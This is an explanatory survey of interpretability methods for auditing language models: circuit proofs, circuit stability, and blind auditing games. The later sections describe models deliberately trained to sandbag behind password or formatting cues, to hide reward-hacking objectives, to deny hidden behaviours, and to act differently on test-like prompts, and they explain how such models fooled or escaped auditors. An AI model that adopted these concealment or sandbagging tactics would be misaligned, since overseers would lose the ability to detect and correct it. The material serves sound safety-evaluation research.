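Knowing the mechanism lets the program check fewer inputs. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies, so a mixture of smaller numbers should do no more harm than the worst of them would do alone. Gross and colleagues proved, for example, that the model must get (50, 12, 7, 30) right if it gets right every input with the same largest and last numbers and only one other number, such as (50, 12, 12, 30) and (50, 7, 7, 30). The program then has to check only these simpler inputs, and it can ignore the order of the numbers by assuming the worst order.

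A shorter proof uses the finding that the attention a number receives depends mainly on its size. The program groups the numbers well below the maximum and assumes the worst case for the whole group, instead of checking each one separately.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Simpler inputs only | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
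| Small numbers grouped | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The models are equally accurate in all three rows. The lower figures come from the proofs, which use the worst case for anything they leave out. Some of these worst cases cannot occur. For example, if a total depends on f(x, y) + g(y, z), a program that minimises f and g separately may use a different value of y in each. Gross and colleagues reduced this error by separating out the part of g that depends on y alone. Without that step, the shortest proof in the table would have guaranteed only 34.9%.

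The bound can also be used to grade the explanation. Several proofs assume that the head's attention follows a single pattern based on size. Proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for models that fit this assumption more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to judge mechanistic explanations from any source, and cites follow-up work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

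The method's main obstacle is that small errors accumulate. The head's attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices. Approximating the product by its main pattern introduces little error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix before multiplying, and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. In practice such errors mostly don't add up like this, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they don't. In a model with dozens of layers, errors would have many more chances to accumulate. Assuming typical errors instead of the worst ones could avoid the problem, but it would give up the certainty that made a proof attractive.

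Even a good bound on average accuracy would be little evidence against a hidden trigger. A model guaranteed to be at least 95.31% accurate could still give nearly 790,000 wrong answers out of 16.8 million, and failing on one chosen input would lower a model's accuracy by only 0.000006 percentage points. Only a bound of exactly 100% would rule out such a failure. The theorem also requires a formal definition of a right answer, which exists for "the largest of four numbers" but which nobody has written for "refuses dangerous requests".

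### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove something different, namely that a circuit keeps agreeing with the full model when the input changes slightly. For every input z within a small distance of the chosen examples, the circuit's output f_C(z) and the model's output f_G(z) must satisfy

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ,

where δ is the largest difference allowed. They join the model and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input. Existing verification software then either certifies that no input in the region breaks the limit or fails to do so. Starting from the whole model, they remove components one at a time and keep each removal that the software can certify.

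They compared this with the usual method, which checks agreement on sampled inputs, using small image classifiers:

| Data | Sampled circuits that held across the region | Components, sampled and certified | Seconds, sampled and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.23 and 2,971 |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.31 and 612 |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.11 and 991 |
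| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 and 180 |

All the certified circuits held, and they were only slightly larger. This is good evidence that a circuit can match the network on a sample of inputs but fail to match it on nearly identical ones. Hadad and colleagues had similar results when they varied the values that replaced the rest of the network. Circuits found using zeros or averages often failed with other values that the network could produce.

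The certificates require thousands of times more computation, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification software cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models. The guarantee also covers only inputs close to the chosen examples. An auditor of Model B could certify a circuit around a set of exam questions and learn nothing about how it behaves on messages from ordinary users.

### One network, several explanations

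Hadad and colleagues also give a small example in which more than one circuit is correct. A toy network has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and combines the outputs of six components by XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0, so the network always outputs x₂. The first component alone gives the same output, and so do the second and fourth together, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂.

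The first three components also form a correct circuit. The second and third cancel each other, so removing both leaves the answer correct. But removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, so an analyst who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that all three were needed.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for multiple explanations of the same behavior in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. In one network that computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons, they found 85 different circuits, any of which could do the task perfectly on its own. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

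Méloux and colleagues also started from the algorithm, as in the arithmetic example. XOR can mean "A or B, but not both", or it can mean "A without B, or B without A". They looked for each version in the network and found 159 ways of mapping one or the other onto its neurons with a perfect interchange intervention accuracy of 1, including matches for both versions.

The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, but no network had exactly one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Language models differ greatly from these networks, and their explanations may be less ambiguous, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks so should have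 to show why.

An auditor who only wants to predict a model's behaviour does not need a unique explanation. If every candidate predicts that behaviour correctly, the auditor can use whichever is convenient. An acceptability predicate, however, concerns how the model reaches its answers, so it could be true under one explanation and false under another. The auditor would then need either a reason to prefer one explanation or a check that all the remaining ones meet the standard.

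Preferring one explanation over another requires assumptions. In statistics, identification assumptions are the ones that must hold for the evidence to support only one answer. If ablating a head stops a model from refusing, an auditor who concludes that the head detects danger is assuming, among other things, that the replacement value was neutral and that the head was not responding to something else about the prompts. The second assumption is false for Model B.

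Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers seldom state such assumptions. None of the ten papers they first selected had a section on identification, and the papers commonly used scores such as faithfulness or ablation effects to support causal claims. Two people then coded 30 papers and found the same general pattern, although the exact counts depended on the coding rules. Checking for a section is a crude measure because researchers can state assumptions elsewhere, so the review is better evidence that the habit is common than of how common it is. Lin and Liu want researchers to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. Auditors could adopt this with little extra work.

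### Why finding the right circuit is hard

Checking all the surviving explanations would require finding them first, and a network with only 50 neurons has about 10¹⁵ possible subsets of neurons. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether an algorithm could avoid searching through them all. Their results concern MLPs, which are only one part of a transformer.

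One of their problems is to find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the model on one input. They prove that this is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in its size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest. Finding a small set of neurons to ablate or patch for a given effect is also NP-hard.

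The problem becomes harder still if the circuit has to match the model on every possible input, which is what safety claims are usually about. For a single input, a researcher can translate the problem into logical satisfiability, for which good practical software exists. Adolfi and colleagues show that the every-input version belongs to a higher class of problems, for which computer scientists do not expect an efficient translation to exist.

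Some weaker questions are easy to answer. An algorithm can quickly find a circuit that reproduces the output on one input, and identify one neuron whose removal breaks that circuit. The rest of the circuit may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues think that popular automated methods, which remove components one by one when doing so changes little, mostly find such circuits. This would explain why the circuits often look right on test data but fail elsewhere.

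If an auditor suspects that 15 components back each other up in producing a refusal, checking whether the refusal on a given prompt survives the loss of any combination of them takes at most 32,768 runs. Each additional component doubles that maximum, so this method is practical for a short list of suspected components but not for a whole model.

These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have a regular structure that makes them easier to analyse. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. Hadad and colleagues got somewhat further by instead requiring a circuit to stay faithful whatever feasible values the rest of the network takes. Under certain conditions, adding components then never breaks a faithful circuit, and removing components one at a time leads to a circuit from which no group of components can be removed without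 losing faithfulness. That circuit may still not be the smallest possible, and each removal has to be verified separately, which is slow.

### Training models to be easier to analyse

Developers could instead train models with simpler mechanisms. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried this at OpenAI by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and in the sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This leaves neurons with few connections, so they cannot easily take part in many unrelated computations.

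They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything else at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were sufficient and necessary in this sense.

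The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Each node is a single neuron or a single channel into or out of a component. One early neuron detects quotation marks, and another records their type. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. Gao and colleagues could describe every connection. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections to the whole network, so someone could plausibly have found the circuit without knowing the task.

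Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 connections, determines whether the model closes one or two levels of a nested list. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and closes two levels if the average is high enough. If this account is right, the average should fall in a very long list, and the model should close only one level when it needs to close two. The full model did fail in this way, and so did dense models of similar ability. An auditor would want a mechanistic explanation to predict failures like this one, which nobody had seen in testing.

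Gao and colleagues examined three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple. Each circuit took about a day to examine. The third, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, was only partly clear. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes. The researchers also say that replacing activations with averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness, and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

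A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability, both to train and to run. Making a model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its ability and its interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models ever to match frontier models.

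Later work supports the claim that sparsity affects how much of a model people can understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the weights remaining in sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models.

For existing models, Gao and colleagues propose training a sparse model alongside the dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a signal for the end of a line had a weaker effect.

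They suggest that developers could feasibly do this for a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as refusal or deception, and use the result in a safety case. The auditor would then draw conclusions about the dense model by studying the sparse one, so the bridge between them would also need checking. If developers trained the bridge only on prompts that look like tests, a sparse copy of Model B might reproduce its refusals perfectly but contain nothing that reveals how Model B treats ordinary users.

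## Whether repeated analyses find the same mechanism

Suppose an auditor finds a refusal circuit in a model, the developer fine-tunes the model, and a second audit finds a different circuit. The fine-tuning may have changed the mechanism, or the search may return a different circuit on every run. To tell these apart, researchers repeat the search on an unchanged model, where any difference must come from the analysis.

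### How an automated search works

GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often study, has 32,491 connections between its components. These connections are called edges. Testing each one by activation patching is slow, and larger models have many more. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced a faster method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which estimates the effect of every edge from a few runs of the model:

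1. The researcher writes pairs of prompts that call for different answers. "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are", and the corrupted version, "The key on the cabinet", with "is". The researcher also chooses a loss L, which is low when the model prefers the right answer to the first prompt.
2. The model runs on both prompts. For each component u, the researcher records its output on the original prompt, z_u, and on the corrupted one, z′_u.
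3. The researcher blends the two encoded prompts, x and x′, in m equal steps. At each step, the gradient gives the rate at which L would change with the input to each receiving component v.
4. The score of the edge from u to v is the change in u's output multiplied by the average gradient:

(z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∂L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂(input of v), for k = 1 to m.

5. The researcher builds a circuit from edges with large positive or negative scores, removes dead ends, and tests the circuit's faithfulness by replacing everything outside it with activations from the corrupted prompt.

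The averaging in step 4 corrects a fault in an earlier method, edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses only the gradient at the original prompt. Suppose a component's output is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the gradients at five blends are −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. The last gradient is at the original prompt, where the loss has levelled off, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0. EAP-IG multiplies the change in output, −1, by the average gradient, −2, and correctly predicts that corrupting the edge would raise the loss by about 2.

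Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small, using five blends, and found that EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. On subject–verb agreement, the task in the example, EAP found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges, and some of its smaller circuits consisted entirely of dead ends. But EAP-IG is still an approximation, and on a task about identifying people in a sentence, its circuits recovered only about 60% of the model's performance when scored in the usual way, while circuits based on real patching quickly passed 80%.

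### Repeating the search

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested how much the circuits found by EAP-IG change when the prompts or settings change. They used GPT-2 small and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, with three tasks. In the name task, the model reads that Mary and John went out and that John gave something away, and must name Mary as the recipient. In the year task, it must complete "from 1741 to 17" with a later year. The third task is subject–verb agreement.

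They measured the overlap between two circuits by the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges the circuits share by the number that appear in either:

J = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|.

For example, two settings of EAP-IG gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges for the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model. The reported overlap of 0.086 implies that the circuits shared three of their 35 distinct edges. Even if the larger circuit had contained all ten edges of the smaller one, the overlap would have been only 10/28, or 0.36, so a low overlap can partly reflect a difference in size. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on roughly 20% of prompts.

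Méloux and colleagues used bootstrap resampling to imitate the effect of a limited sample. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and ran the whole search on each. They also tried newly generated prompts and, except for subject–verb agreement, paraphrases. The table gives the average overlap between pairs of circuits. The last column is the share of prompts on which the resampled circuits disagreed with the full model.

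| Task and model | Resampled | New prompts | Paraphrases | Error, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 21% |
| Years, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 21% |
| Names, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Names, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 69% |
| Names, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 11% |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 80% |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 75% |
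| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 8% |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8. Only the last row meets this threshold, and it is odd because the recorded divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the model's is zero, although the two disagreed on 8% of prompts.

The resampling figures may exaggerate the problem. Bootstrap resampling is meant to imitate collecting a new dataset of the same size, so the first two columns should be similar. But for names in the base Llama model, resampled prompts gave an overlap of 0.39 and an error of 66%, while new prompts gave an overlap of 0.86 and an error of 15%. The two experiments probably differed in something else, such as the number of prompts.

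Part of the variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues also measured each edge's exact effect on individual prompts. This effect typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. When they estimated the effects with EAP, the variation was often larger than the average effect, so the approximation adds noise to an effect that already depends on the prompt.

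The results also depended on the settings. When the researchers varied several settings at once for the year task in GPT-2 small, 330 searches selected 464 different edges between them. The most common edge appeared in 92% of the resulting circuits, but only 94 edges appeared in at least 30% of them. The amount of noise used to corrupt the prompts also affected which edges the search selected.

### Different circuits that do the same thing

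*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) also found many different circuits, and tested whether the differences mattered. The study used five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open models whose training text is public. The task was to copy a word from an earlier sequence. The input was five unrelated words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again, and the model had to predict the target.

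The researchers kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were in the training text. They used four frequency bands and a control that drew on all four. For each of the five conditions, they ran three searches with fresh prompts on each of the five models, which gave 75 circuits. Their main search method was ACDC, which tests edges one at a time and removes those whose removal changes the model's output by less than a set threshold. ACDC measures the effect of each removal directly, but the full set of searches took about 736 GPU hours.

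| Pythia model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy, same condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

In the largest model, circuits from two searches under the same condition overlapped by only 0.39 on average, and changing the word frequency barely lowered that overlap. Yet a circuit found with one set of words worked almost as well on the others. Circuits from repeated searches in the same frequency band were also interchangeable. On another circuit's test prompts, each reached 99–102% of the accuracy it had on its own.

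Edges found in at least three of the five conditions formed a shared core that recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70M parameters. This core also contained most of the heads that carry out the two-step copying mechanism described earlier. Requiring edges to appear in all five conditions was too strict. In the 1.4B model, the edges that met this requirement alone kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy.

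Bayat Makou and colleagues also took the edges they classed as specific to one band and added them to the strict core. These edges improved accuracy on other bands 81–97% as much as on their own. This result is less informative than it looks, because the improvement in each model equals the entire gap between the strict core and the full circuit. The added edges therefore probably included many that several conditions shared, and those would help in other conditions too. The tests of whole circuits don't have this problem.

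Whole circuits did not transfer equally well in both directions, however. In the 1.4B model, circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on common words, but circuits found with common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for common words. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement supports this explanation. Circuits again transferred well, but those for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

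They also patched the residual stream from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In models above 70M, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, whether or not the bands matched. This worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24, where the stream may already contain the answer. The result therefore shows that the models represent answers in the same form for rare and common words, but it is weaker evidence about whether they compute those answers in the same way.

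To test whether circuits transfer even when they should not, the researchers trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the two rules depended on different components. The same search procedure then found an average overlap of 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore detect two mechanisms this distinct, although competing mechanisms in a large pretrained model may be harder to separate.

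### How both results can be true

In both studies, repeated searches often returned different edges. The studies differ mainly in what they measured next. Circuits that share few edges can still do the same job, because a network may have several ways of passing on the same information and a search for a small circuit will usually keep only one.

Suppose every working circuit in a model needs the same ten edges plus either of two interchangeable five-edge routes. If one search keeps the first route and another keeps the second, both circuits work, but they share only 10 of their 20 distinct edges, an overlap of 0.5. A circuit made of only the shared edges would fail because it would contain neither route. If five searches each keep one route, at least three must keep the same one, so the edges found by a majority of searches form a working circuit. This resembles the result in the 1.4B model,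 where the strict core failed and the majority core succeeded.

Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish between noise in the search, several equally good small circuits, and several independent pathways in the model itself. Their evidence directly supports the first two but is only consistent with the third. After they removed a circuit, the rest of the model got no test prompts right in 69 of the 75 cases, and one out of 225 right in each of the other six. The alternative routes must therefore have depended on shared parts, since none could do the whole task without the removed circuit.

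Besides interchangeable routes, inaccurate circuits may explain some of the variation that Méloux and colleagues found. The Llama circuits for the name task disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts, and different settings produced circuits of only 3 to 12 edges. Two circuits that describe the model this poorly may differ simply because both are wrong. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used EAP-IG to select as many edges as ACDC had, the EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the accuracy of models above 70M parameters, compared with 79–99% for the ACDC circuits. The search method and circuit size can therefore matter more than which prompts an auditor samples.

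The way researchers test faithfulness can hide the difference. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from any component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. In the 1.4B model, the strict core's accuracy was 85 percentage points higher under this test than under one that kept only the selected connections. An auditor who saw only the higher score would think the circuit was nearly complete when much of it was missing.

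An auditor also cannot infer a circuit's function from its overlap with another circuit. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming a capital's country with one for naming the category of a thing, such as "gems" for diamonds. Their components had an overlap of 0.58, and the category circuit achieved a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit achieved only 0.2 on the category task. Two circuits for comparing numbers had a similar overlap, 0.64, and each worked well on the other's task. Very high and very low overlaps are informative, but most of the overlaps measured in repeated searches are in between.

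### Measuring stability without a cut-off

Some instability comes from having to include or exclude each edge. If the threshold is 0.50, an edge that scores 0.51 in one search and 0.49 in the next enters one circuit and not the other, although its estimated importance has hardly changed. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, avoids this by giving each edge e a graded importance,

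c(e) = E[L(M without e) − L(M)],

which is the average change in the performance measure L when the edge is ablated. Sun then ranks all the edges and compares two rankings by Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. A model is stable on a task if the average correlation between its subtasks stays above a chosen level, however the researcher divides the task up.

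Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with over 79,000 edges, dividing the problems into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand. At a correlation of 0.4, all the subtasks formed one group. At 0.6, they split into about five groups, including one for problems where the first number is longer and another for problems where the second is. The model was also more accurate when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. This difference in behaviour, together with the difference in circuits, suggests that the model doesn't treat a + b and b + a as the same problem.

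This measure helps find subtasks that a model handles differently, but it has two drawbacks for an audit. First, rank correlation gives weight to all 79,000 edges, and Hanna and colleagues object to such measures because nearly all edges are irrelevant to any one task. Two analyses that agree on the important edges could have a lower correlation because they order thousands of unimportant ones differently. Second, noise alone can reduce the correlation, and an auditor would need to repeat the analysis of a single subtask to learn by how much.

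Another approach builds stability into the search. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, average a model's gradients over paraphrases of each prompt, so that effects of the wording tend to cancel. They then look for directions that the averaged gradients share, and rank attention heads and MLP weight matrices by their contribution to those directions. The method needs no corrupted prompts, which removes one of the choices that can change a circuit. On 12 tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, Zhang and colleagues report results comparable to or better than those of EAP and its variants.

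Averaging across paraphrases is safe only if the wording is irrelevant. Model B's refusals depend on whether the wording resembles a test, so an auditor who treated an exam question and a user's message as paraphrases would average out the difference the audit was supposed to find.

Auditors should also train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) more than once, because each one starts from random weights. Barez and colleagues list instability across random seeds as a known failure mode of SAEs. If an audit relies on a feature labelled "deception", the auditor should train another SAE on the same activations and check whether it contains a feature that is active on the same texts and has the same effect on the model's behaviour.

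### What an auditor may infer from one circuit

When a single circuit passes a strict faithfulness test on new prompts, its edges are enough to produce the behaviour on prompts of that kind. If ablating the circuit also removes the behaviour, the rest of the model cannot produce it alone under the same conditions.

Finding one circuit does not establish that each of its edges is needed, or that edges outside it play no part. This matters when an auditor wants to identify the component responsible for a behavior, for instance to monitor or edit it. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches, and five for models with a billion parameters or more, then keeping only the edges that appear in most of the results. The 0.8 overlap that Méloux and colleagues suggest is a reasonable standard for claims about particular edges, but it is too strict for claims about what a circuit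 does. The circuits in the larger Pythia models would fail it even though they work on each other's prompts.

Repeating an analysis also cannot correct a bad choice of prompts, such as using only exam questions to search Model B. Rare exceptions are hard to detect too. The transfer test on the Pythia circuits could reliably detect only accuracy differences of at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so it could easily miss a separate mechanism that acts on one prompt in a thousand.

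An auditor comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can use repeated searches of the original model as a baseline. Two searches of the unchanged 1.4B Pythia model find circuits that overlap by about 0.4, so the same overlap between the old and new circuits would not by itself show that fine-tuning changed the mechanism. The auditor would need to show that the old and new circuits differ more than repeated searches of the old model do, and that the old circuit no longer works when its edges are tested in the new model.

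## Blind audits of models with planted faults

Repeated searches can agree and all be wrong, so testing whether an audit finds real faults requires someone to know the fault beforehand. In an auditing game, a red team deliberately trains a fault into a model, and a blue team examines the model without knowing what the fault is. The researchers then compare the blue team's report with the fault the red team planted. A model built for this purpose is called a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

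If every model in an auditing game has a fault, the game can measure how often auditors find faults, but not how often they would flag a model that has none. If auditors only have to say whether a fault exists, they could get a perfect score by flagging every model.

### One hidden objective, four teams

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective of reward hacking, or earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well. They then trained the model to conceal this objective when people tried to draw it out. Three of the four blinded teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (2026) by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues.

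People can therefore uncover at least one objective that a model has learned to hide. But all four teams were looking for the same objective, so the result gives no detection rate for other faults. The number of teams that succeeded doesn't by itself show how much any one tool, such as an SAE, contributed. The game also included no models without a planted fault, so it couldn't measure false positives.

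Later audits have reused some of its techniques. In user persona sampling, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to keep a secret when writing as the assistant may still reveal it when writing as the user. In text completion, the auditor removes the chat format and has the model continue raw text.

A human team can audit a model blind only once, because afterwards they know what the fault is. Bricken and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by having AI agents audit the same model, since an agent can start each attempt with no memory of the last.

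### Models that hide what they can do

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) added models without planted faults to the game. A model sandbags when it hides what it can do, for example by deliberately failing a test of dangerous capabilities. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute.

The red team trained two models, Cedar and Oak, to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. The rules required the password to improve a model's performance by at least 10 percentage points on some task, which let the researchers prove that the model could do better. Both models resemble Model B in that a cue in the prompt decides which of two behaviours appears. Cedar's cue was a string of otherwise unused tokens, and Oak's was whether the description of the available tools was indented by two spaces or four.

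Three other models were sound, but the red team had trained odd behaviors into two of them to mislead the blue team. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and use probes. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each sound model.

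| Model | What the red team built | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks by imitating a much smaller model | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking challenges; overuses double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound; overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound; switches languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound; a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

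The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was a sandbagger. The team's stated probabilities may be exaggerated because the rules rewarded confident answers, but its ranking was also poor.

The blue team reached most of its first-phase verdicts by reading transcripts and trying prompts. Cedar's mistakes looked natural because the red team had trained it to reproduce the smaller model's output probabilities. The blue team also found innocent behaviour suspicious. An automated reader flagged Baobab's 49.9% score on a science test as a possible attempt to look neither weak nor strong. Yew was a copy of the model that the blue team had received as a trustworthy reference, with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected a larger model to be more capable and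 grew suspicious when it wasn't.

The probes did better. The blue team trained them on activations recorded while a model played an honest or a dishonest character, and they gave Cedar clearly higher scores across many tasks. But double negatives triggered them in Baobab and Oak, and they also gave Maple high scores because the team had calibrated them on too few ordinary conversations. The team could not tell which results to believe and largely ignored them, including the correct one. The rules also gave the probes some protection by barring the red team from training its models to evade white-box detectors, which a real adversary might do.

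Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. A feature labelled as the assistant acknowledging that its information might be incorrect was more active when Cedar took tests than when it chatted. Similar evidence could easily have led a blue team to accuse the original, sound Llama model, whose strongest feature on the same tests concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model was refusing nothing. The researchers remained divided on whether SAEs would have helped.

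### Training as a test

Training was the most effective method in the game. The blue team fine-tuned a model on a single correct solution to a test question and measured how much its score on that test improved. Cedar improved greatly on the tasks where it had been sandbagging, which is how the team caught it. The team ran out of time before trying the method on hacking challenges, where it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

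This training removed the sandbagging every time, but it was less reliable for detecting it. Baobab, which was not sandbagging, also gained 10 points on the science test, so the team continued to suspect it. Training on a different task did not help with Oak, which sandbagged too selectively. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour, which is a reason to detect it as well as remove it, though a tester who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to know why its score was low. The Institute adds that the promising methods need more access than outside evaluators often get.

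Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained a model to answer questions about itself more honestly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, rightly or wrongly, and then truthfully said whether its answer was right. They then gave both the original and the fine-tuned model a secret objective, such as sharing a user's location with an outside address, and told them never to reveal it. The original model denied having an objective every time, while the fine-tuned one nearly always confessed. The fine-tuned model made false confessions in at most 1% of the runs where it had no secret objective.

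That result is much better than what the sandbagging teams achieved, but the problem was easier. Li and colleagues had written the objective into the prompt, so the model only had to report text from its prompt. A model whose objective comes from training may have no such text to report, and may be unable to describe the objective.

### Fifty-six models

Auditing games played by people are too slow for comparing many tools, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, which consists of 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and an AI agent that audits them. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

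The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They fine-tuned some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. They fine-tuned others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a fictional model had shown the behaviour, then used a system prompt to identify them as that model. Both methods produced the behaviour, but many of the models disclosed it when asked, which would have made the audit too easy.

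Sheshadri and colleagues therefore collected prompts that made the models confess and trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained them to reproduce answers that revealed nothing. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) also uses bad examples, so it penalised the confessions directly, and the KTO models confessed less than the SFT models. Each of the 14 behaviours was planted in two ways and concealed in two ways, which gives the 56 models.

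The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target and change its system prompt. In 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool:

- *Four black-box tools:* writing the start of the target's reply for it (prefilling), user persona sampling, text completion, and a set of transcripts from Petri, an automated tester.
- *Five white-box tools:* two kinds of steering, SAEs, activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, and the logit lens, which converts the activations at a middle layer into the tokens they would predict if they were the final ones.
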